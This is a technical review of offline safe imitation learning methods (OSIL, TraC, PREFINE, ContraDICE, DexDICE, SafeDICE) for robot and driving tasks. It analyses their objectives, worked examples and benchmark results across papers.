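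The comparison omits UNIQ and SafeMIL. A comparison with SafeMIL would have been especially informative, because it learns its cost from nearly the same loss as OSIL and differs mainly in how it turns that cost into a policy.

### What the contrastive loss and the labels contribute

Removing the contrastive loss raised the average cost over the six tasks and left the return about the same. The exception was Swimmer, where the loss did not help. This supports the idea that grouping neighboring steps improves the cost model, but it does not show why. The improvement could come from slow-changing features, smoother costs or something else.

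Most other tests use only Circle2, the task in which SafeMIL did much worse than ranking. Among segments of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, shorter ones generally gave better policies and took less time to train. Steps that are far apart in a drive may have little in common, so making their vectors similar probably removes useful distinctions.

Burnwal and colleagues also reduced the number of labeled trajectories from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. OSIL became gradually less safe but stayed ahead of the baselines at each size. They attribute the decline to coverage, since fewer demonstrations show fewer ways to be unsafe. Cutting the unlabeled set from 673 trajectories to 500, 200 and 100 had a similar effect, presumably because both the critic and the cloning depend on that data.

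OSIL's results also depend on the penalty setting, which was tested at five values between 0.0001 and 0.1, both as a fixed λ and as λ̄ in the adaptive formula. The adaptive version reached lower costs but was sensitive to λ̄, which is therefore as hard to set without trials as η in DWBC and β in SafeMIL.

### Mislabeled demonstrations

Real labels contain mistakes, such as when a reviewer marks a harmless maneuver as unsafe. To test how such mistakes affect OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues replaced 10, 20 or 50 percent of the labeled set in Circle2 with trajectories from the unlabeled data that were not high-cost. OSIL's performance declined as the share of mislabeled trajectories grew, but it still outperformed the baselines at 20 percent, the only level at which the baselines were also tested.

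A gradual decline is what the Bradley-Terry loss should produce. If a share n of the labels are typical unlabeled drives, the labeled frequencies become (1 − n) d_N + n d_U, and their ratio to the unlabeled frequencies becomes

(1 − n) d_N/d_U + n.

The ratios keep the same order for any n below 1, but they move closer together as n increases. At the junction, the ideal scores of the hazard and the shared road differ by 0.68 with perfect labels, 0.59 with 20 percent noise and 0.41 with 50 percent. A learner with plenty of data could still tell the two places apart, but one with 50 trajectories will make more mistakes.

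Systematic errors would be worse than this random noise. If the camera always flags legal right turns, those turns become common in the labeled set and rare elsewhere, so the learner gives them a high cost. More labels from the same camera would only reinforce this error.

### Learned and true costs

One test of OSIL's cost model replaces it with the true cost and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. In the three velocity tasks, the two versions perform almost identically. In Circle2, the true cost gives better results, so part of the remaining gap there comes from the cost model. In Goal1 and Button1, the learned cost also leads to low-cost policies, but their returns are lower than with the true cost.

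The lower return in navigation is consistent with the earlier concern about the labeled data. The unsafe robots in Goal1 and Button1 reach more goals and press more buttons than the average robot in the unlabeled set. The cost model is trained without any signal that the contacts are unsafe and the goals are not, so it probably assigns cost to both.

Burnwal and colleagues also compared predicted and true total costs for the unlabeled trajectories. The predictions were good in Walker, Ant and Circle2 but only partly successful in Swimmer, Goal1 and Button1. Surprisingly, the policy learned from predicted costs was as good as the one learned from true costs in Swimmer but not in Circle2. A model can rank whole trajectories correctly and still assign costs to the wrong steps, and the critic is trained on the costs of single steps.

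### Low-reward demonstrations in the unsafe set

In all of these tests, the labeled demonstrators were unsafe but good at the task. In practice, a set of bad examples might well include other failures, such as a robot that never reaches its goal. Burnwal and colleagues tried this in Circle2 and Goal1 by adding low-reward trajectories to the labeled set and widening the unlabeled set to include low rewards. None of the methods they tested learned a safer policy.

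The paper gives two reasons. First, a robot can earn a low reward in many ways, including standing still, moving back and forth, circling or heading in the wrong direction, and a small labeled set cannot cover them all. Second, the unlabeled set now contains every combination of reward and cost, so the learner cannot tell which behavior to imitate. High-return trajectories dominate the unlabeled data, and all the methods ended up imitating them, including their violations.

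In the junction example, adding labels for incompetence weakens the signal from the labels for danger. Suppose again that 5 percent of the unlabeled drivers park at the junction. If all labeled drivers are unsafe in the original sense, the hazard is 2.29 times as common in the labeled data as in the unlabeled data. If half of the labeled drivers are parked instead, the ratio for the hazard falls to 1.14, while the ratio for parking is 10. The learner then scores parking as highly suspect and the hazard as barely suspect, even though parking is safer.

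This failure limits what "undesirable" can mean in this problem. Burnwal and colleagues leave this case to future work and say a key limitation is the need for many high-return unlabeled trajectories. A learner with reward labels, however, can put low-reward and unsafe trajectories in the same set.

### Contrasting good and bad trajectories directly

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2024) presents TraC, a method that needs the total reward and total cost of every trajectory. TraC labels the safe trajectories with the highest rewards desirable and all unsafe trajectories undesirable. In the Safety Gym tasks, it also labels the lower-reward half of the safe trajectories undesirable.

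TraC learns neither a cost nor a critic. The policy itself serves as the classifier, through the score

ψ(τ) = ω Σ_t γ^t log[π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)],

where π_ref is a clone of the whole dataset and ω is a scaling setting. The score is positive if the new policy makes the trajectory's actions more likely than the clone does. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the loss is −log σ(ψ) for a desirable trajectory and −log(1 − σ(ψ)) for an undesirable one, apart from weights.

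TraC's loss fixes the main defect of subtracting the unsafe likelihood, which is that the loss could fall without limit. For an undesirable trajectory, TraC's loss is 0.69 at ψ = 0, 0.13 at ψ = −2 and 0.007 at ψ = −5. Once the policy clearly avoids the trajectory, moving further away from it barely lowers the loss.

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all 38 DSRL tasks, and its average cost met the limit in 34. It also had higher average returns than a policy cloned from the safe trajectories. But when they trained on the undesirable trajectories alone, the policy usually earned very low returns, and in one task, where a simulated ant runs in circles, its cost was also very high. A bounded loss keeps training from pushing the policy away from bad behavior indefinitely, but it doesn't specify what the policy should do instead.

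TraC also depends on its labels. Seo and colleagues ran it with rewards and costs estimated by classifiers trained on 10 high-performing and 10 safe demonstrations. It met the cost limit in 29 of 38 tasks, but its average normalized return was 0.19 in Safety Gym, 0.35 in a second family of robot tasks and 0.23 in driving. Gong and colleagues, who used true labels, had reported 0.40, 0.61 and 0.53. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test protocols.

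Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, start from a policy that already performs well and make it safer. They adapt direct preference optimization, a technique for fine-tuning language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A recording contains only one action per state, so PREFINE draws the second action from the current policy. If the recorded action a⁺ comes from a safe trajectory, the sampled action a⁻ counts as the worse one. If the recorded action comes from an unsafe trajectory, the roles are reversed. For each pair, the loss is

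−log σ(β[log π(a⁺|s)/π_ref(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)/π_ref(a⁻|s)]),

where π_ref is the original policy and β is a setting. A cloning term on the safe actions helps to preserve the original skill.

The assumed preferences are often doubtful. As the policy improves, its own action in a safe driver's state may be just as safe as the recorded one, but the loss still ranks it as worse. Verma and colleagues track how often the two actions get different safety labels. This share fell from about 70 to 62 percent in a Cheetah task and from 54 to 38 percent in Walker, which they interpret as cleaner supervision. But the loss depends on one action being safer than the other, so the decline could equally mean that fewer pairs are informative.

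The original policy exceeded the cost limit in all 12 tasks, while PREFINE met it in 11. But the average normalized reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, a larger drop than the paper's description of "expert-level" performance suggests.

The methods need different information:

| Method | Safety labels | Information about the task |
|---|---|---|
| OSIL | 50 unsafe trajectories in the main tests | Unlabeled trajectories that perform well |
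| TraC | Total cost of every trajectory | Total reward of every trajectory |
| PREFINE | 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories | A high-reward policy, and high rewards in the safe trajectories |

The unsafe half of PREFINE's loss could in principle be computed from the data available to OSIL, using a policy cloned from the unlabeled set as the original policy. That data would not be enough to compute the safe half or the term that clones safe actions. When Verma and colleagues removed only the cloning term, the policy's cost fell further, but its return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

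## Adding safe or expert demonstrations, 2025 and 2026

An unsafe demonstration shows what to avoid but not what to do instead. The methods described so far choose what to do by copying something from the unlabeled data, so a few parked cars at the junction could lead UNIQ to park there almost every time. A demonstration labeled as good shows the learner what to do directly. If the expert never parks at the junction, the learner has evidence against parking, which it can't get from unsafe drivers who never park either.

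Kim and colleagues explain in *DemoDICE* that a few good demonstrations cover only a small fraction of the possible states and actions, so a policy trained on them alone easily ends up in situations they don't show. Two newer methods therefore keep the unlabeled data. ContraDICE adds expert demonstrations to the undesirable ones, while DexDICE uses two kinds of good demonstration instead of unsafe labels.

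### Imitating an expert while avoiding bad examples

Hoang and colleagues present ContraDICE in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*. (The same formulation appears in *DualCOIL*, apparently a later version of the paper.) With d_E for the expert's stationary distribution and a weight θ, the policy should

minimize KL(d_π‖d_E) − θ KL(d_π‖d_N).

The second term rewards distance from the unsafe data, which made the objective that Jang and colleagues rejected unbounded. To see what the expert term changes, write d for d_π and collect the terms:

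(1 − θ) Σ d log d − Σ d (log d_E − θ log d_N).

The function d log d is convex and the second sum is linear in d, so the objective is convex whenever θ is at most 1.

The same condition determines how the objective treats unfamiliar behavior. Suppose driving along the sidewalk has an estimated frequency of 0.0001 in both the expert and the unsafe data. A policy that always does it scores −(1 − θ) log 0.0001, which the learner tries to minimize. With θ = 0.5 the score is 4.6, so the objective discourages driving on the sidewalk. With θ = 1.5 it is −4.6, so the objective encourages it. As long as θ is below 1, the objective gives more weight to imitating the expert than to avoiding the unsafe drivers' behavior.

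The rejected objective would also be convex if the term that moves the policy toward the unlabeled data had a weight above 1. But the unlabeled data is a mixture that includes unsafe behavior, while ContraDICE moves the policy toward behavior worth copying.

Convexity doesn't remove every infinity. With exact frequencies, taking the detour still scores minus infinity, as it did under the rejected objective. ContraDICE avoids this only because a classifier's estimate of how often unsafe drivers take the detour is above zero. For a single decision, the solution is then proportional to

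(d_E/d_N^θ)^(1/(1−θ)).

Suppose the expert follows the safe policy at the junction, and the learner estimates that unsafe drivers take the detour 1 percent of the time:

| θ | Detour | Shared road | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert only) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Like UNIQ, ContraDICE can overshoot, but only toward something the expert does. The expert never parks, so ContraDICE gives parking no weight, however rare it is among unsafe drivers.

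For training, Hoang and colleagues rewrite the objective as

(1 − θ) KL(d‖d_U) − E_d[Ψ], where Ψ = log(d_E/d_U) − θ log(d_N/d_U).

Here d_U covers the unlabeled and expert data together. Two classifiers supply the ratios, and Ψ acts as a reward that is high for expert-like steps and low for undesirable ones. Adding the flow constraint leads to a loss with an exponential, as in SafeDICE. To make it more stable, they use the inequality e^x ≥ 1 + x to replace the exponential with a straight line. The result, apart from a squared penalty on the implied reward, is

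minimize over Q: (1 − γ) E_{p_0}[V(s)] − E_U[exp(Ψ/(1 − θ)) (Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')])].

This is the inverse Q-learning loss applied to reweighted data, without the reversal that UNIQ makes. Multiplying d_U by exp(Ψ/(1 − θ)) gives the solution formula above, so the method in effect imitates that distribution. It then trains the policy by behavior cloning weighted by exp(Q/β). In tests, the linear version of the loss did better than the original with its exponent clipped.

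### What the undesirable demonstrations contribute

The experiments measure task performance, not safety. They use nine simulated robot tasks, and the undesirable demonstrations show random, mediocre or otherwise weak behavior. A score of 0 matches random behavior, and 100 roughly matches the expert. Each of the 18 datasets has one expert trajectory, 10 or 25 undesirable ones, and an unlabeled set that combines a full dataset of weaker trajectories with 1 to 100 good ones.

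| Method | Labeled data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert trajectory | Expert | 2.9 |
| SafeDICE | Undesirable | 19.5 |
| Cloning the unlabeled data | None | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL, an earlier method | Expert | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without undesirable data | Expert | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | Expert and undesirable | 94.1 |

One expert trajectory greatly improves the score when the learner can combine it with unlabeled data. Adding the undesirable trajectories raises the score on all 18 datasets, by another 15 points on average, but the gain varies widely. The score rises from 34.5 to 92.1 on one dataset for Relocate, a robot-hand task, but only from 104.7 to 105.0 on a dataset for opening a door. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because Hoang and colleagues set θ separately for each dataset, from 0.2 to 0.8.

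They also varied the number of labeled trajectories. With one expert trajectory, performance was good with a single undesirable trajectory and peaked at about 10. Without undesirable data, it took three to five expert trajectories to reach the peak. They estimate from this that two to five undesirable trajectories are equivalent to about one expert trajectory. This makes undesirable data useful if bad examples are much easier to find, but the estimate may not apply to safety, because random behavior differs from expert behavior at nearly every step, while an unsafe drive may differ from an expert's for only a few seconds.

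Setting θ to 1 or more generally gave poor results, even with a modified loss that allows such values. When there were many expert trajectories, an older method, ILID, sometimes beat the version of ContraDICE that uses no undesirable data. Hoang and colleagues say this is because ILID discards unlabeled steps that have no connection to the expert data. ContraDICE keeps those steps and may give some of them large weights by mistake.

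### Staying within safe behavior instead of matching it

ContraDICE needs at least one demonstrator who is both safe and skilled. DexDICE, by Seo and colleagues, instead uses one small set of demonstrations that is safe but possibly slow, and another that achieves high returns but may break the rules. Their stationary distributions are d_S and d_H, respectively. The unlabeled data again provide wider coverage.

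One way to combine the two sets is to stay close to both distributions by minimizing KL(d‖d_H) + w KL(d‖d_S) for some weight w. However, the learner then also copies the safe demonstrators' slowness. Suppose drivers can choose a slow detour, a fast and safe bypass, or a shortcut through a hazard. Safe drivers almost always take the detour and never take the shortcut, but the learner estimates their probability of taking the shortcut as 0.01 instead of zero.

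| | Detour | Bypass | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drivers (estimated) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| High-return drivers | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Matching both, w = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Matching both, w = 1 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Matching both, w = 5 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Staying within the safe support | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The policy goes through the hazard when w is small and takes the detour when w is large. No value of w makes the bypass the policy's main route, because safe drivers rarely use it.

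DexDICE uses only the support of d_S, which is the set of state-action pairs that safe demonstrators visit at all. The policy should

minimize KL(d‖d_H) subject to d(s,a) = 0 wherever d_S(s,a) = 0,

along with the Bellman flow constraint. If a cutoff correctly excludes the hazard, the policy keeps the high-return drivers' preferences among the two remaining routes and takes the bypass 75 percent of the time.

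The rest of the derivation follows SafeDICE. A multiplier λ enforces the support constraint, and the cloning weights are exp(A − 1), with

A(s,a) = log(d_H/d_U) + λ 1_S(s,a) + γ E[ν(s')] − ν(s).

The indicator 1_S is 1 inside the estimated safe support and 0 outside it, so the weight of every sample inside is multiplied by e^λ. In the example, λ = 5 reduces the use of the hazard from 60 to 1 percent. That share reaches zero only in the limit of infinite λ.

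Seo and colleagues tested the principle in an 11-by-11 grid world where they could calculate all distributions exactly. Matching reduced return when the safe demonstrators were inefficient, even with the best w between 0.01 and 100. The support constraint kept return high and cost low.

### Finding the boundary of the safe support

Because actions are continuous, DexDICE has to estimate the support. It trains a classifier to separate the safe demonstrations from the unlabeled data and converts its output into the ratio d_S/d_U. It then sets a cutoff on this ratio, allowing a fraction q of the recorded safe steps to fall below it. The main experiments use q = 0.01.

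Suppose 40 percent of unlabeled drivers take the detour, 20 percent the bypass and 40 percent the hazard. The estimated ratios are then about 2.4 for the detour, 0.25 for the bypass and 0.025 for the hazard. Trips on the bypass make up about 5 percent of the safe demonstrations and have the lowest ratios among them. With q = 0.01 the cutoff is 0.25, which keeps the bypass and removes the hazard. With q = 0.1 the cutoff rises to 2.4, which removes the bypass too. Raising q for safety therefore first removes the fast, safe routes that cautious drivers seldom take, which DexDICE was designed to keep.

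The opposite error is more dangerous. If the safe drivers really drove through the hazard 2 percent of the time, q = 0.01 would allow it. The constraint would then have no effect, and the policy would follow the high-return drivers through the hazard 60 percent of the time. A support constraint limits where the policy may go but not how often, so a violation that is rare in the safe demonstrations can become frequent in the learned policy.

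### The zero-violation theorem

Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal policy never visits the unsafe region, meaning the state-action pairs that appear in the unlabeled data but that safe demonstrators never visit. The proof uses the fact that the ideal classifier output, d_S/(d_S + d_U), is zero there. If the learned classifier is never off by more than ε, its output in the unsafe region is at most ε, so any cutoff above ε rejects the whole region. In the example, the ideal outputs are 0.20 for the bypass and 0 for the hazard, so a cutoff of 0.10 separates them if the classifier's errors are below 0.10.

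The theorem needs several things to hold:

- The safe demonstrations contain no unsafe step.
- The steps used to set the cutoff are independent draws from d_S.
- The classifier's error is at most ε everywhere, and the ideal output exceeds 2ε for all but the rarest safe behavior.
- The policy stays inside the estimated support and visits no state-action pair vastly more often than the unlabeled data does.
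- q is larger than q_0 + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where q_0 is the share of safe steps with low ideal outputs and n is the number of recorded safe steps.

The policy then makes no unsafe visits with probability at least 1 − δ.

The main experiments don't meet all of these conditions. Their "safe" trajectories only need a total cost below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, so many could contain unsafe steps. The last condition requires more than 18,400 independent steps for 95 percent confidence with q = 0.01, even if q_0 is zero. Ten trajectories may not have that many steps, and neighboring steps are far from independent.

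The classifier is not accurate enough either, at least by one measure. For 11 tasks, Seo and colleagues report its area under the ROC curve, the chance that it scores a safe sample higher than an unsafe one. The values range from 0.64 to 0.95, and on eight of the tasks they are higher than those of four other ways of estimating the support. But if the unsafe samples in this test match the theorem's unsafe region, the theorem would require a value of about 0.99 or more.

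The policy learned by weighted cloning is a bell curve over actions, so it gives every action some probability. In a test on six tasks, 14.9 percent of its steps fell outside the estimated support. Seo and colleagues added a filter that adjusts each proposed action until the classifier accepts it or the search reaches its limit. The filter cut that share to 0.9 percent and the mean normalized cost from 0.45 to 0.36, while the return fell only from 0.65 to 0.62. It is probably a better safeguard in practice than the theorem, though it can be no more reliable than the classifier.

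### Results in simulation and on a robot

The benchmark covers the 38 DSRL tasks, with 10 safe trajectories, 10 high-return trajectories and the whole dataset as unlabeled data. The table gives normalized return followed by cost, where a cost of 1 equals the limit. Both matching methods use w = 0.1, but one trains only on samples from the safe demonstrations and the other on samples from all the data.

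| Task family | DexDICE | Matching, safe data | Matching, all data | Cloning high-return data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.37 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.68 | 0.47 / 1.84 | 0.46 / 1.99 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.46 / 1.02 | 0.63 / 1.41 | 0.57 / 1.47 |
| MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 0.50 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 1.79 | 0.76 / 1.68 |
| Tasks within the limit | 31 | 32 | 12 | 5 |

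DexDICE gets a clearly higher return than matching with safe data at a similar level of safety, though matching with safe data meets the cost limit on one more task. DexDICE's average costs are about two thirds of the limit, so its policies do commit violations, and in a task where a car drives in circles, the cost is twice the limit.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the support constraint, because matching with safe data learns from only 10 trajectories, and matching with all the data keeps a weight that would be far too small in the junction example. Unlike the grid world test, the benchmark didn't include other weights.

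In further tests on six tasks, DexDICE struggled with two safe demonstrations but not with six or more. It also struggled when only 5 percent of the high-return demonstrations were safe, because the two sets of demonstrations then have little behavior in common. This share ranges from 3 to 52 percent in the main benchmark. If the two sets have no behavior in common, the objective has no finite solution.

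Seo and colleagues also trained a real wheeled robot to reach a goal past two obstacles. One person recorded 114 runs with a joystick, including 10 deliberately aggressive runs and 10 deliberately cautious ones. Coming within 65 centimeters of an obstacle counted as a violation. DexDICE reached the goal in all 10 trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and had no violations. A policy cloned from the cautious runs succeeded in eight trials, took 36 seconds and spent 3.8 percent of its time in violation. Matching with all the data also succeeded in eight trials, took 15.9 seconds and spent 0.7 percent of its time in violation.

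The robot test matters because all the other evidence for these methods comes from simulation, but it is small. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Seo and colleagues also checked the policies first in a simulator with the same layout, so the policies were not entirely free of trials. The team used q = 0.2 instead of the benchmark's 0.01.

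### The effort behind each kind of label

An expert demonstration for ContraDICE takes much more effort than an unsafe label, because a reviewer has to confirm that the whole drive is safe and that the driver is good at the task. The effort is manageable because one such demonstration was enough in the experiments. But a single expert may show only one way to handle each situation, and any violation in the demonstration becomes behavior to imitate.

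DexDICE requires two easier judgments, one about safety and one about return. Reviewers still have to vet the safe drives, but it doesn't matter how slow those drives are. A company could often pick out the high-return drives automatically, for example by trip time. Seo and colleagues point out that if a speed limit changes, only the safe set needs new labels. The robot experiment suggests an even simpler approach, asking someone to drive cautiously 10 times and quickly 10 times.

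This design doesn't use existing unsafe examples, such as crash recordings. These could settle some cases at DexDICE's weakest point, the boundary of the safe support, where the classifier has little data to distinguish an unsafe action from one that is just unusual for a cautious driver. Safe examples would be just as useful to ContraDICE and the unsafe-only methods, because a few cautious drives could show that the shared road is acceptable even though unsafe drivers use it too.

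## Comparing the benchmark results across papers

SafeDICE is a baseline in the UNIQ, SafeMIL, OSIL and DexDICE papers, so we can check how well its results carry over between studies. In its own paper, SafeDICE had a lower mean cost than plain behavior cloning on all five tasks. When Burnwal and colleagues reran it for SafeMIL, it clearly beat behavior cloning on only one of six tasks. The table gives mean costs above the constrained-RL reference, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

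| Task | Cloning | DWBC | SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 ± 4.4 | 18.9 ± 9.9 | 6.9 ± 4.9 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 ± 27.1 | 118.4 ± 31.6 | 142.6 ± 38.7 |
| Ant | 38.5 ± 6.3 | 44.6 ± 6.0 | 41.0 ± 8.4 |
| Circle2 | 83.4 ± 8.8 | 84.7 ± 7.8 | 65.4 ± 7.7 |
| Goal1 | 10.3 ± 1.8 | 15.1 ± 2.6 | 11.1 ± 2.0 |
| Button1 | −10.7 ± 10.8 | −15.4 ± 6.4 | −11.1 ± 5.0 |

Circle2 is the only task where the intervals for SafeDICE and cloning don't overlap. The lower cost in Walker is probably real too, but the intervals overlap slightly. SafeDICE's normalized return is within 0.06 of cloning's on every task, so the two policies seem to behave similarly.

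The odd result is on Swimmer, where SafeDICE's policy has a total cost of at least 142.6 per run, since the reference policy's cost can't be negative. That is close to the unsafe demonstrations' mean of 167. Underestimating the unsafe share can't explain the high cost, because subtracting even a little of the unsafe behavior should bring the cost below cloning's. The cause must be errors elsewhere in the method or variation between the five training runs.

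The other papers report similar results. In their work on OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeDICE performed much like cloning in most domains. Seo and colleagues found that SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks. In the experiments by Hoang and colleagues, it had a lower cost than cloning in 10 of 12 settings, but often only slightly.

### Where the results agree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. SafeDICE did well in Walker in every one of these papers that includes a Walker task. It closed most of the cost gap in the original experiments, and in DexDICE's comparison its cost was 40 percent of the limit. The original Walker task comes from a different suite, but it also limits speed. Walker is easy for other methods too, and most of the baselines in the OSIL experiments learned low-cost behavior in it. A paper that includes Walker will therefore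 make SafeDICE look better than one that tests only navigation.

How much SafeDICE lowers cost relative to cloning also depends on the mixture of safe and unsafe data. Outside Walker, its cost in the original experiments was 16 to 28 percent lower than cloning's. Hoang and colleagues' rerun found a similar reduction, 12 to 28 percent, when half of the unlabeled trajectories were safe. When only a fifth were safe, the results ranged from a 4 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase. With 100 safe trajectories among 1,700, the largest reduction was 2 percent.

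The costs in the original experiments suggest that, outside Walker, SafeDICE removed only about half as much unsafe behavior as it should have. If it always removes half the correct amount, the unsafe share of its target falls from 50 to 33 percent in an even mixture, from 80 to 67 percent when a fifth of the data is safe, and from 94 to only 89 percent in the most unsafe mixture. The benefit could therefore disappear when safe behavior is scarce, because the same relative error leaves a much larger unsafe share.

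This may not explain the SafeMIL results, because Burnwal and colleagues don't report how many of their 200 unlabeled trajectories are unsafe. Jang and colleagues also found that SafeDICE outperformed the baselines at an unsafe share of 0.80, but they ran that test in Walker, where SafeDICE's subtraction seems to have been nearly complete.

### Intermediate costs and missing violations

Burnwal and colleagues attribute SafeDICE's results to the intermediate-cost trajectories in the OSIL data. These trajectories could explain why the learned policy keeps some unsafe behavior, but not why the method resembles cloning. In the earlier speeding example, exact subtraction still removed all of the extreme speeding, which would lower the cost noticeably.

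The SafeMIL data are a better test of this explanation because they leave out the middle half of the cost range. SafeDICE still failed to improve on cloning in Swimmer, Ant, Goal1 and Button1, so it can fail without intermediate costs, though they may make the problem worse.

Seo and colleagues blame gaps in the unsafe demonstrations instead. That explanation doesn't fit the SafeMIL data well, because the 50 labeled trajectories and the unsafe part of the unlabeled set both come from the top quarter of trajectories by cost. The 50 could still miss some kinds of violation by chance, but the selection rule doesn't favor any kind.

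DexDICE's comparison also casts doubt on coverage as the main cause. COptiDICE receives the true cost of every recorded step, so it has no such gaps, yet it exceeded the limit on 19 tasks. SafeDICE also failed on 17 of these. The two methods' mean costs differ by no more than a fifth of the limit on 27 of the 38 tasks. If missing labels were the main problem, two methods with such different information would probably not fail on the same tasks so often.

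A shared cause seems more likely. Both methods reweight recorded behavior, and both may have trouble learning a policy that differs enough from data containing many violations. Comparing each method with a policy cloned from all the unlabeled data would help to check this, but Seo and colleagues cloned only high-return demonstrations. They also don't state how many unsafe demonstrations SafeDICE received, which matters for their explanation because the pools they could draw from contain between 130 and 4,117 trajectories.

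The amount of data can't fully explain the differences in results either. The baselines trailed OSIL at every dataset size Burnwal and colleagues tested. Hoang and colleagues used at least 1,700 unlabeled trajectories in Safety Gym, close to the 2,000 in most of the original tasks, but SafeDICE still barely improved on cloning when few of those trajectories were safe.

### Changes to the training settings

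The SafeMIL rerun also changed how SafeDICE was trained:

| | Original experiments | SafeMIL rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled trajectories | 2,000 or 5,000 | 200 |
| Labeled unsafe trajectories | 10 to 80 | 50 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.1 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 512 | 128 |
| Training steps | 1 or 1.2 million | 1 million |

The OSIL experiments use the same penalty, learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the SafeMIL rerun. Burnwal and colleagues ran the original SafeDICE code for OSIL, which makes a programming error less likely but doesn't remove the effect of these settings.

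The learning rate is 30 times lower than in the original. Adam, the optimizer in the OSIL experiments, typically moves each parameter by up to about the learning rate per step, so a million steps allow a change of about 10. That is large for a network weight, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily leave the networks undertrained.

Raising the gradient penalty from 0.1 to 10 could help or hurt. A stronger penalty makes one overconfident discriminator output less likely to spoil the estimate of α, but it also blurs real differences between safe and unsafe actions.

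Seo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much this setting can matter. For the action filter in DexDICE, they retrained the method with a penalty of 10 instead of 0 on the classifier that identifies safe behavior. Before filtering, the normalized cost in one circling task was 0.70, compared with 0.27 in the main experiments, and the return was 0.52 instead of 0.27. In a Cheetah task, the cost was lower, at 0.26 instead of 0.45. DexDICE uses its classifier differently from SafeDICE, so these numbers can't be transferred to SafeDICE.

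None of the papers tests SafeDICE with both groups of settings on the same data. Hoang and colleagues came closest to matching the data by running it on the original Goal and Button demonstrations, but they also changed the mixture to 80 percent unsafe. Their main experiments isolate the effect of having fewer safe trajectories. The effects of the training settings, intermediate costs and label coverage have not been separated from one another.

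### Different versions of DWBC

DWBC's results are even less consistent. It had a lower cost than cloning on four of five tasks in the SafeDICE paper, but a higher cost on five of six in the SafeMIL rerun. In Goal1, its excess cost was 15.1, compared with 10.3 for cloning, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. In the UNIQ experiments, DWBC had a lower cost than SafeDICE in 11 of 12 settings.

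These papers use the same name for different procedures. Jang and colleagues tuned η, the setting for the unsafe share, while Burnwal and colleagues fixed it at 0.5. If the true share was well below 0.5, the discriminator's loss could fall without limit, which might be why the policy did worse than one trained by behavioral cloning.

Hoang and colleagues changed the cloning weights. If the discriminator's output h is 0.1 for one action and 0.9 for another, the usual weight, 1 − h, favors the action with the lower output by 9 to 1. Their weight, 1/h − 1, favors it by 81 to 1. In the junction example with the correct η, their weight would make the policy go through the hazard about an eleventh as often as it takes the shared road, instead of about a sixth. Such weights overshoot the safe policy, and this overshoot could lower the cost for the same reason UNIQ's own objective does.

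So the UNIQ experiments don't show that the original weighting beats SafeDICE, and the SafeMIL experiments don't show that a tuned DWBC is worse than behavior cloning.

### Ratios of cost above a reference

Burnwal and colleagues summarize the SafeMIL results by stating that its median performance is 3.7 times better than that of the best baseline. For each task, they divide the best baseline's cost above the reference by SafeMIL's. They report these ratios:

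| Task | Reported ratio |
|---|---|
| Ant | 29.88 |
| Swimmer | 5.97 |
| Walker | 5.54 |
| Goal1 | 1.86 |
| Button1 | 0.51 |
| Circle2 | 0.12 |

The median of 3.7 is the average of the middle two of the six ratios, those for Goal1 and Walker. To its credit, the comparison sets a demanding standard by measuring SafeMIL against the best baseline on each task. But the ratios are unreliable when the cost is close to the reference's.

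In Walker, SafeMIL's excess cost is 1.19, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, the Walker ratio would be 2.6 and the median would fall to about 2.3. If SafeMIL's cost were instead 0.1 below the reference's, the Walker ratio would be about −69 and the median would drop further, to 1.2. The median would then be worse because the policy was safer, which shouldn't happen with a measure of safety.

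Button1 has a related problem, because every method's cost there is below the reference, so the costs are negative. Dividing DWBC's −15.41 by SafeMIL's −10.26 gives 1.5, which would make SafeMIL look better even though its cost is higher. The reported 0.51 avoids this, but dividing these costs in either order doesn't give 0.51. Using 1.5 instead of 0.51 wouldn't change the median, since both are below Goal1's ratio.

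The ratio for Ant is large mainly because SafeMIL's excess cost there is only 0.86. In absolute terms, SafeMIL beats the best baseline by about 25 in Ant and 50 in Swimmer, even though the ratio for Ant is five times higher. OSIL's reported factor of 2.8 also depends on a reference policy, but a different one.

Differences in cost avoid these problems, because subtracting one method's result from another's cancels the reference's cost. On average over the six tasks, SafeMIL's cost is 30 lower than cloning's and 8 lower than the ranking method's. These averages give more weight to tasks with high costs, so they should be read alongside the results for each task. On Circle2, for example, the ranking method's cost is 34 lower than SafeMIL's.

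### Choosing settings without trials

Jang and colleagues chose the settings that gave each baseline its best test performance, although the original problem doesn't allow choosing settings this way. This favored the baselines, so it can't explain SafeDICE's lead in that paper.

DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks with the same cutoff setting on every task, and on 36 when Seo and colleagues picked the best of six settings for each task after seeing the test results. They use the selected settings in what they label an exploratory comparison with SafeDICE, and the fixed setting for their main results.

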